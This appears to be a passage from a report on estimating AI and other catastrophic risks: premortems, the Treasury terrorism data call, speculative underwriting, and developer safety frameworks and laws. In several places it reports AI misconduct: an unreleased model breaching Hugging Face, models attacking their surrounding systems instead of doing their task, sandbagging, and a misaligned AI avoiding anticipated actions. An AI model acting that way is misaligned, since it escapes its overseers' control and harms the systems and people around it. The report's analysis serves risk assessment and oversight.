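Once people have pictured a disaster, they may stop caring how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this *probability neglect* and has warned that it leads governments to spend heavily on remote dangers that frighten people. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the amount by less than half. A board that has just heard a moving account of deaths in a blackout might approve the same budget whether the chance of a blackout is 3% or 0.03%.

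Detail causes a different error, because it can make a less probable scenario seem more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people rated an earthquake in California that causes a deadly flood as more probable than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake flood cannot be more probable, because every deadly flood in California is also a deadly flood in North America. The earthquake makes the story more convincing because it explains how the flood could happen.

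The same arithmetic applies to the lost-skills blackout. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the neighbouring distributors buy the same agent, a 50% chance that they and the distributor then let their engineers go, and a 10% chance that a faulty update then disables every agent. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3%. If the staff add that it happens in January, when people are most likely to freeze, the story becomes more gripping, but its probability falls to about 0.25% if every month is equally likely. Writing out the steps helps protect a team from mistaking a gripping story for a likely one. The team should also estimate the chance of losing power for weeks by any route, which must be at least 3% and could be higher because of routes that nobody has described.

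Premortems are especially prone to both errors because the leader has told everybody to treat failure as certain. That assumption helps people find reasons for failure but is useless for estimating its likelihood. The distributor should therefore score the scenarios on another day, preferably with some scorers who were not at the premortem.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues more broadly in his 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking* that people imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain, which lets them oppose almost anything. They consider only the downsides of acting, although doing nothing also has a worst case. If the distributor rejects the agent, a shortage of dispatchers might slow repairs after a winter storm, and patients who depend on electric breathing equipment might die at home.

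This is a good reason to hold a second premortem, for the decision not to buy. The leader announces that turning the agent down was a disaster, and the staff explain why. The board can then compare the two lists and ask how likely each item is and what it would cost to prevent. Clarke's argument holds despite Schneier's criticism as long as worst cases are only one part of the decision. Clarke himself proposes adding possibilistic thinking to calculations of probability, not replacing them. Miller and Rosenblum's experience still suggests that Schneier has identified a real danger, because they report that participants can use a premortem to water down a plan or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk. A fixed end date for the exercise would limit this.

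People also draw their ideas of AI failure from poor sources. Avin notes that novels and films have to entertain, and that they tend to give AI a body, usually a robot's, because that is easier to show. A team that grew up on such films may overlook dull software that sets the order of repairs. Asking crew supervisors and control-room engineers helps, since they know the ordinary ways things already go wrong.

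Bareis and colleagues object to speculation about uncontrollable AI on political grounds. They describe an "if and then" pattern, in which a writer raises something that might happen and soon treats it as a problem that needs policy now. Critics quoted in their review say such speculation has drawn American lawmakers' attention away from the harms AI already causes. Bareis and colleagues want people to focus less on the largest conceivable harm and more on how AI fits into institutions and infrastructure.

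This criticism applies much more strongly to a story about a future superintelligence than to a premortem on a real contract. The distributor's staff are asking who can override the agent, who depends on the vendor and who loses their job, the sort of questions Bareis and colleagues want people to ask. But the "if and then" pattern could still appear in the boardroom. If the minutes of the premortem record that the agent "caused" a blackout, a director who missed the meeting may not realise the staff had only assumed this.

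### AI executives rehearse the aftermath

Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through scenarios for what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think that a cyberattack is the most likely cause and that it could cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

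These rehearsals differ from a premortem in their purpose. Klein's teams imagine a failure so that they can change the plan before launch, while the executives Curi describes are preparing for public anger and for politicians who may try to shut AI down. Their planning includes testing worst-case scenarios, but it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. That preparation is reasonable for a company, but it would not help a city without water. The companies may be doing more to prevent such an event than the article covers.

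Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. Their prediction is weak evidence about likelihood. The insiders are unnamed, the article does not say how many there were or what counts as "major", and people who have spent weeks rehearsing a disaster probably find it easy to believe in. But the insiders know more than outsiders about what their newest models can do, and it would be odd for them to invent a prediction that makes their own products look dangerous.

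Power is one of the services the insiders expect to lose. The distributor can find out in a single day whether its staff could run the network with the agent switched off, and it doesn't have to decide first whether the insiders are right.

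## Pricing an attack that has not happened: an insurance exercise and its proposed use for AI

Insurers can work out what a disaster would cost them without first estimating how likely it is. Every year since 2017, the US Treasury has required them to do this for a hypothetical terrorist attack that its officials devised.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Until then, commercial policies had generally not excluded terrorism. Afterwards, according to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), insurers lacked the data to model or price the risk reliably, and many of them raised premiums sharply or stopped covering it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. After a large enough attack, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above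 a deductible. To learn how such an attack would affect insurers and the government, the Treasury requires insurers to provide information in an annual "data call".

### A Tuesday morning in Atlanta

The scenario in the 2024 data call was a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023. The Treasury specified the street corner, the wind and the boundaries of the contaminated area. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers under the policies they had in force that day, and break down the total by who would pay.

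An insurer can look up which buildings and employers it covers within a marked area on a map, so it can estimate what a specific attack would cost it, but not what "terrorism" in general would. The date determines which policies apply, and the hour suggests how many people are at work. Every insurer gets the same facts, so the Treasury can add their estimates into a meaningful total, which would be impossible if each had imagined a different attack.

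The table adds up the results that the Treasury published in the 2024 and 2026 editions of the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*.

| Data call | Imaginary target | Insured loss | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
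| 2026 | Data centres in Ashburn, Virginia | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

The breakdown for Atlanta is more surprising than the total, and officials could hardly have guessed it from a general discussion of terrorism. About 96% of the government's money would go to "captives", insurers that companies set up to insure themselves. The larger ordinary insurers would get nothing, because their losses would stay below their deductibles.

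The totals leave out small insurers, lawsuits and uninsured losses. Lawsuits made up an estimated 12% of insured losses from the 2001 attacks.

The Ashburn scenario is the closest to an AI disaster because it combines a physical attack with a cyberattack on a large cloud-computing provider. The cost depends mostly on how long the outage lasts, so the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) also specifies when services return. A quarter return after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and all after a week. Cyber losses made up about $12.9 billion of the total.

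But under the form's instructions, each insurer also chooses the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most. If two insurers choose different providers, the Treasury's total includes losses from both failures, although the scenario disables only one provider. The loss from any single provider's failure could therefore be well below $12.9 billion.

None of these questions asks how likely the attack is.

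### Adding the missing question

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a similar exercise for the most capable AI systems, with estimates of likelihood as well as loss. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An event can move from unimagined to imagined, and from imagined to observed. Learning about new catastrophes only after they happen would be very slow and involve great harm, so the researchers want people to imagine them sooner. They also want to counter the "Lucretius problem", the writer Nassim Taleb's name for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

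The procedure runs in a cycle:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed narrative of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, people who assess risks for insurance, estimates how likely it is over a stated period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real catastrophes and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the figures for real and imagined events into one estimate of the risk.
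5. It publishes the narrative and the estimates.
6. It writes a new narrative, and the process starts again.

For the electricity distributor, the agency could write a narrative of the lost-skills blackout, setting it on a particular January morning and listing the districts that lose power and the day each gets it back. The hospital, the water company and the distributor's insurer could then estimate their own losses.

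Carpenter and colleagues also want narratives to include a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the loss. In the blackout, this might be the night the vendor sends its update to every distributor at once. If the vendor had tried it on one distributor first, the others would have kept their agents. The company can ask for staggered updates however likely the underwriters think the blackout is.

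### Rate × time × average loss

The loss model comes from insurance. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of catastrophes in *t* years, and let *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on be the loss from each. The total loss is:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where *n* = *N*(*t*)

Both the number of catastrophes and their sizes are random. If they happen at a constant rate of λ a year, the average number in *t* years is λ*t*. If the average loss is *m*, and the sizes don't depend on the number of events, the expected total is:

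E[*X*(*t*)] = λ × *t* × *m*

For example, a catastrophe with a rate of 2% a year and an average loss of $50 billion has an expected loss of 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year and $10 billion over ten years. If every such event cost exactly $50 billion, though, no decade's losses would be $10 billion. There would be an 82% chance of no loss, a 16% chance of a $50 billion loss, and a 2% chance of a loss of $100 billion or more. An insurer that collected $1 billion a year would break even on average, but a catastrophe in its first year could bankrupt it.

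An analyst who uses only history estimates the rate by dividing the number of past events by the number of years. Until the first event, the estimated rate is zero, and so is the expected loss. If the true rate is 2% a year, there is a 67% chance of seeing no events for 20 years. If a $50 billion catastrophe then happens in year 21, the estimated rate jumps to 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, and the expected loss to $2.4 billion a year. That is more than twice the true expected loss, even though the true rate has stayed at 2%.

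Twenty years without an attack are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any rate from zero to about 15% a year. If the average loss were $50 billion, the expected loss could be anything from nothing to $7.5 billion a year, which is too wide a range to help much. The $50 billion would also have to be a guess, since there are no past losses to average.

The distributor can use the same formula to judge a safeguard. The blackout has a 3% chance over ten years, or roughly 0.3% a year. If it would cost the region $8 billion, the expected loss is about $24 million a year. A hand-switching team that cut the risk by 90% would reduce that loss by about $22 million a year, which the distributor can compare with the team's wages. On the Australian grid, the same team made no difference to the rating. But if the distributor itself would have to pay only $100 million after a blackout, its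 own expected loss would be $300,000 a year and the team might look like a waste of money, so the board needs to know whose losses a figure includes.

### What the model can and cannot show

Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much an analyst misses by not speculating. If the analyst counts a share π of an imagined risk, the shortfall is (1 − π) × λ × *m* a year. An analyst who counts a quarter of the $1 billion risk misses $750 million.

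This shortfall is relative to the underwriters' estimate, though, not the true expected loss. The researchers assume that the analyst cannot do better than the underwriters, and that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Suppose the underwriters say 2% a year and the true rate is 0.02%. The true expected loss is $10 million, so the underwriters are wrong by $990 million, while an analyst who ignored the risk would be wrong by only $10 million. The model can be used to calculate the cost of ignoring good estimates, but not to test whether the estimates are good.

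The paper's three main recommendations also depend on its assumptions.

**The writers and the underwriters should be different people.** People who did not write a story should find it easier to call it wildly unlikely. The separation is sensible, but the researchers assume it in their model and don't derive it. They also consider what happens if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. A single inflated estimate could then push the total past the point where a regulator would ban a technology, especially in the early rounds, when few other estimates balance it. The agency could check whether separation helps by asking the writers for their own estimates and comparing them with the underwriters' estimates.

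**Teams should study several kinds of catastrophe in parallel.** Expected losses add up, so the total is too low if a team leaves any kind out. Suppose the $1 billion risk is a cyberattack, and an engineered pandemic that would cost $5 trillion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The pandemic adds $5 billion a year to expected losses. A team that spent every round on cyberattacks would refine the smaller estimate and miss the larger one. The chance of a terrible year, unlike the average loss, also depends on how the disasters are related. The model treats catastrophes as independent, though the researchers accept that real ones may cluster or trigger one another. An insurer that relied on independence could hold too little in reserve.

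**Writing detailed narratives** reduces the random scatter in underwriters' loss estimates in the model but does not change their average. So it would not correct a mistake that all the underwriters share. Vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is.

Detail also makes it unclear which event the probability refers to. An attack on one street corner at 11 a.m. on one Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so a useful rate has to cover a class of events, such as all attacks of this kind on American cities. But then *m* has to be the average loss for that class, and the underwriters have estimated the loss only for Atlanta. Multiplying the rate for all cities by that loss gives the right answer only if Atlanta is typical.

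### Events that nobody imagines

The published estimate covers only catastrophes that have happened or that somebody has described, and the calculation does not show how much risk it leaves out. After 30 narratives, a board could easily mistake the running total for the whole risk. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who speculate may become overconfident in this way.

Two teams working separately could roughly estimate how many scenarios they have both missed. If each lists 20 scenarios and 16 appear on both lists, a method that biologists use to count wild animals puts the total at 20 × 20 ÷ 16, or 25, so there may be only one that neither team found. If the lists share just four, the estimated total is 100, and both teams have missed 64. The method assumes that all scenarios are equally easy to think of, which is certainly false, so the true total is probably higher. Little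 overlap would still be a clear sign that the teams should keep looking.

Publishing the narratives also carries a risk, because attackers can read them. A misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, might also avoid the actions its overseers had prepared for and choose one they had not imagined. The researchers therefore suggest keeping some narratives private, but this would leave outsiders less able to check the estimates.

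### Losses that may have no average

The formula uses an average loss, which may not exist for some kinds of disaster. Suppose every catastrophe costs at least $1 billion, and the chance that it costs more than *z* billion is 1/*z*^α. A smaller α means a "heavier tail", with more of the danger in rare, enormous losses.

| α | Chance that a catastrophe costs over $100 billion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
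| 2 | 0.01% | $2 billion |
| 1.1 | 0.6% | $11 billion |
| 1 | 1% | Infinite |

The last two rows describe quite similar dangers, and telling them apart would take hundreds of recorded catastrophes. However, one has an average of $11 billion, while the other has no finite average.

Real losses have a limit, since a catastrophe can't destroy more than everything. But with a very heavy tail, the average depends mostly on the limit one chooses. If α is 0.5, a ceiling of $1 trillion gives an average loss of $32 billion, and a ceiling of $100 trillion gives $316 billion. Carpenter and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the average is finite, which is a large assumption for AI catastrophes that could affect the whole world.

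Instead of relying on an average, analysts can estimate the chance that a year's losses will exceed each of several amounts. These estimates are meaningful even if the average loss is infinite. The Federal Insurance Office uses a commercial computer model to make them for cyberattacks. In one ransomware scenario, insured losses would reach $200 million, the minimum for government payments, about once every 50 to 100 years, which is a yearly chance of 1% to 2%.

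Insurers' own losses always have a finite average, because most policies have limits. The programme also stops paying at $100 billion a year. The Federal Insurance Office used commercial models to estimate that sabotage at a nuclear plant near New York could cause $240.8 billion of damage to other people's property. An insurer could correctly report what it would owe after such an attack and still leave out most of the harm.

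### Underwriters with nothing to check against

Underwriters normally set a price, see what they pay out in claims and adjust. They cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, and this is also where their errors are least likely to average out. Many insurers use commercial terrorism models to answer the Treasury's question, so 700 answers may contain the same mistake. The Treasury compares insurers' premium figures with those held by state regulators, but this does not test whether an attack on Atlanta would cost $10.1 billion.

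The likelihood of an attack is even harder to estimate. NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurers, supports the terrorism programme but told the Treasury that terrorism remains "fundamentally an uninsurable risk", partly because insurers can't predict when attacks will occur. Ten years of pricing imaginary attacks for the data call have given the industry practice in estimating *m* for terrorism, but not λ.

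The agency could build a modest record of underwriters' accuracy by including smaller events that will probably happen soon, such as a day-long failure of a major cloud provider. Underwriters who were badly wrong about those would deserve less trust on the larger ones, although accurate prices for small failures would not prove that anyone could price a catastrophe.

### A data call for AI

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) asked the US government to set up a similar programme for AI in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. In April, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had met leading banks to discuss the dangers of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Carpenter and colleagues saw the meeting as a sign that nobody was ready.

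They argue that only a government can get enough insurers to take part. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market with its own disaster scenarios, included 57 underwriting firms in its 2023 exercises, whereas more than 700 insurers may have answered the Treasury's 2017 data call. The terrorism programme spends only $4 million to $7 million a year. This excludes the insurers' own time, and the Treasury estimates that its form for larger insurers takes about 90 hours.

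The writers accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and could trigger other catastrophes, which would make it much harder to price than a bomb, but they argue that many of the losses would still be familiar. Their argument works well for the heatwave attack, because a city without power loses about the same amount whether the attacker misled an AI agent or cut a cable. It is much weaker for harms that insurers don't cover, such as the collapse of a democracy.

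They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. The existing data call can't do that, because insurers answering it must assume that the attack has happened. An AI version would have to add the question about likelihood from *Dark Speculation*, which is the part without a track record.

In the wider debate over insuring AI, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI safety risks in a way that encourages companies to reduce them, while an article for the Institute for Law & AI argues that they could. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is developing risk models for insurers, admits in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that sophisticated models for the most advanced systems are still missing. A data call could produce useful scenarios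 and loss estimates even if nobody sold a policy, though it would not settle this debate.

The closest official work is on terrorism and cyberattacks. The Treasury and the National Science Foundation are planning research centres to improve how insurers model both. The federal terrorism insurance programme expires at the end of 2027, and bills in both houses of Congress would extend it to 2034. The programme covers only attacks by people trying to coerce the public or the government, so a faulty update that blacked out a region would not qualify.

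Insurers may also soon stop covering the risks that an AI data call would measure. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when policies come up for renewal, because they consider the risks too broad and obscure to price. An insurer that had excluded AI could then truthfully report zero losses from a disaster that would cost its customers billions. To get a useful answer, the government would have to ask how much customers would lose in total, including uninsured losses.

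## How frontier AI developers choose and score catastrophic risks

Companies that build the most capable AI models also have to assess catastrophes that have never happened, and they largely decide for themselves which ones to consider. Twelve companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks since a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). These frameworks matter to the electricity distributor because its agent runs on a model that someone else built and tested.

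Nvidia's framework scores hazards by likelihood and severity, much as a risk matrix does, while OpenAI and most other developers test what their models can do.

### Nvidia's scale from 1 to 64

Nvidia makes AI chips and also releases its own models. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give its formula, which has applied since August 2025:

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

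Two of these terms are sums, so in full the formula is:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
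| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

The live-line accident scores 18, which is its frequency (3) times its severity (4) times its observability (1.5). Nvidia gives no percentages for frequency, so this example assumes that the distributor's staff call a 30% chance over ten years "medium", for 3 points. Severity is 2 + 2 = 4 because death is permanent and the current kills instantly. Observability is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 because an out-of-date work record is hard to detect (1 point), but the accident can happen only where a crew is working (0.5). Here are all three scenarios, scored in the same way.

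| Scenario | Likelihood | Severity | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave attack | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Live-line accident | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 18 |
| Lost-skills blackout | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The blackout ranks last, although it would kill over a thousand times as many people as the accident. Multiplying ordinal scores distorts many rankings, but the bigger problem here is that Nvidia's "severity" doesn't include the number of people harmed, so a sudden, permanent harm gets 4 points whether it kills one person or a million.

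The scores also depend on how staff interpret the terms. If they take "duration" to mean how long the fault lasts, a few seconds of current would count as transient, and the accident's score would fall from 18 to 11.25. Nvidia's sample entry, for a model that spreads disinformation, scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after. The table can't produce a 49, because the highest score below 64 is 48. The number may be a placeholder, but readers couldn't learn the method from it.

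Observability is still a useful addition, since an ordinary matrix ignores whether anyone would notice a fault in time. Simkin and colleagues put little weight on the exact score and want engineers to compare risks across models. But a scale that leaves out the number of victims is a poor basis for comparing catastrophes.

Before this detailed scoring, Nvidia rates each product's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings places the product in one of five levels. An agent that acts without a user's approval is at level 5, and an independent committee has to approve its risk assessment. With human oversight, the same agent could be at level 4, where the head of the business unit approves the assessment. This step would be more useful to the distributor than the score, because its staff can look up whether an engineer has to confirm each switching action.

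### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with broad areas of capability instead of individual hazards. OpenAI puts an area on its tracked list only if the risk meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
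- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could cause the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of, for example, 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI's tracked list has three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI also studies five "research categories" without setting the same kind of thresholds for them. These include sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use, and nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI moved off the tracked list partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

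OpenAI also removed persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explains in the framework that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations.

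The criteria exclude much of what worried the experts in the Delphi study. Their top five risks included false information, competition between developers and power centralization, none of which is on OpenAI's tracked list. Testing a model can't measure competition between developers, and power can become concentrated over many years without any single moment of harm.

Two of the distributor's scenarios would also fail. The heatwave attack kills 80 people, far short of thousands. The lost-skills blackout is severe enough, but testing a model could not show how many engineers the neighbouring distributors have dismissed. A company that deploys AI therefore can't use its supplier's list of risks as its own.

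"Measurable" is the most debatable criterion. OpenAI has a practical reason to require it, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But how bad a danger is has little to do with how easily people can measure it. The research categories are a sensible compromise as long as OpenAI keeps trying to build the missing tests.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind committed in 2025 to assessing capabilities that could help a model "undermine human control", while the closest items in OpenAI's framework are research categories. Anthropic's approach is more similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI notes that its use of separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards parallels Anthropic's policy.

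### Why developers measure capability

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, reported a risk level for each category before and after safeguards. The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in OpenAI's decisions. It kept "High" for capabilities that significantly increase an existing danger and "Critical" for capabilities that create a new kind of danger.

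| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
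| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI can't release a model rated High until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs these safeguards during development, and OpenAI has to halt development until it specifies safeguards that would meet that standard.

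Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, explain that capability tests are common because they are fairly simple to run and avoid the uncertainty of estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. A developer can quickly find out whether a model can break into a test computer, but it has no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate their rate.

Capability thresholds also don't need a forecast date, because they apply whenever a model reaches them. A risk register that expects a danger in 2030 is wrong if the technology arrives in 2027. The distributor could use a threshold too, by reviewing its staffing as soon as the agent can handle a simulated storm without help.

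The main drawback of capability thresholds is that equally capable models can pose very different risks. Suppose a developer gives a model to 200 vetted security researchers, and a competitor lets anybody download an equally capable one. Both models cross the same threshold, but the second is much more dangerous because the harm also depends on who has the model, what else they can do and what obstacles they face. Caputo and colleagues add that tests can miss dangers from models with uneven abilities and don't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. Tests also give only a lower limit on what a model can do, since a more skilful user may get more out of it than the testers did.

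Without a likelihood, nobody can compare a High rating in biology with a High rating in cybersecurity, or add the two. It is also hard to tell how effective a safeguard must be. Suppose the distributor will accept at most a 1% chance of a live-line accident over ten years. The present chance is 30%, so a physical lock would have to stop about 97% of the commands that would otherwise kill someone. The distributor could not calculate that figure if it knew only that its agent was "capable of closing a live circuit".

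Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. If each model is compared only with the previous one, ten releases that each add 10% to the danger will multiply it by 2.6, although no single step looks large. OpenAI's "net new" criterion avoids this by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. But another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could allow standards to fall across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' approaches in *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) and says the choice of baseline is still an open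 question.

### The first model over the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. In one assessment, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026).

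The framework had some effect on what OpenAI did. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI attributes the slowdown partly to Astra's results and partly to another of its unreleased models breaching Hugging Face in July, so the threshold was not the only cause.

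The evidence for the safeguards includes two test results. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

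These are large improvements, but they don't show how likely a severe attack is. If an attacker tried ten tricks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real tricks aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that detects misuse and stricter limits on suspicious accounts. An estimate of the remaining risk would have to account for all of this and the number of people likely to try. The framework calls for an assessment of residual risk but sets no numerical limit on it. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already criticised the same gap at the High level, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

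A threshold also works only if somebody recognises the capability in time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admitted the company was not monitoring the model that breached Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It did not announce a revision until 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and in September it still judged Astra by the 2025 framework's two conditions. The revision would cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. That threshold would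 apply to AI in general, whereas the existing ones apply to particular dangers.

### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025, and the Act's duties for these models began to apply that August. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

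The Code's process has four steps:

1. The developer identifies systemic risks. It must always include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it must look for others.
2. It writes scenarios for each risk.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of harm, using model tests and other evidence. It can express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers.
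4. It compares the result with criteria that it set in advance, usually tiers of capability, and decides with a safety margin whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer that signs the Code therefore has to estimate likelihood even if its own framework relies on capability thresholds. It also has to consider manipulation, which OpenAI left out of its framework. But each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow every step of the Code and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

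Loss of control is probably the hardest of the four compulsory risks to estimate, partly because people disagree about what it means. Stix and colleagues point out that the Code's definition could include an incident that people later bring under control, while the International AI Safety Report's definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control. They scored 12 published scenarios from 0 to 100 on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop the harm. They did not estimate likelihood. The scenarios fell into three broad groups, from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, to "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction.

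It is useful for the distributor to score persistence, because two blackouts that begin the same way may differ in length: one may end within a day because engineers can switch by hand, while the other lasts for weeks. Stix and colleagues also recommend limiting a system's access and permissions, which reduces the danger even if nobody knows how likely a failure is. For example, the distributor could let the agent open circuits on its own but never close them.

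California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is narrower. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Harm above the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, counts as catastrophic only if it comes about in one of a few ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists them:

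- AI helps somebody create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- An AI system carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- An AI system evades the control of its developer or user.

The heatwave attack might qualify as a "catastrophic risk" under California's law, if the agent runs on a model that the law covers. The lost-skills blackout is the deadliest scenario in the distributor's portfolio, but it wouldn't qualify however many people it killed, because a faulty update is not a weapon, a crime or an escape from control.

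California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must also publish a framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The framework must describe the developer's safeguards and thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the developer must review it every year. After any material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*. These large developers must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models, normally every three months.

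SB 53 doesn't specify how developers should score risks or how much risk they may accept. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the law as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's extra duties. The law's main benefit is that developers can no longer quietly weaken their promises.

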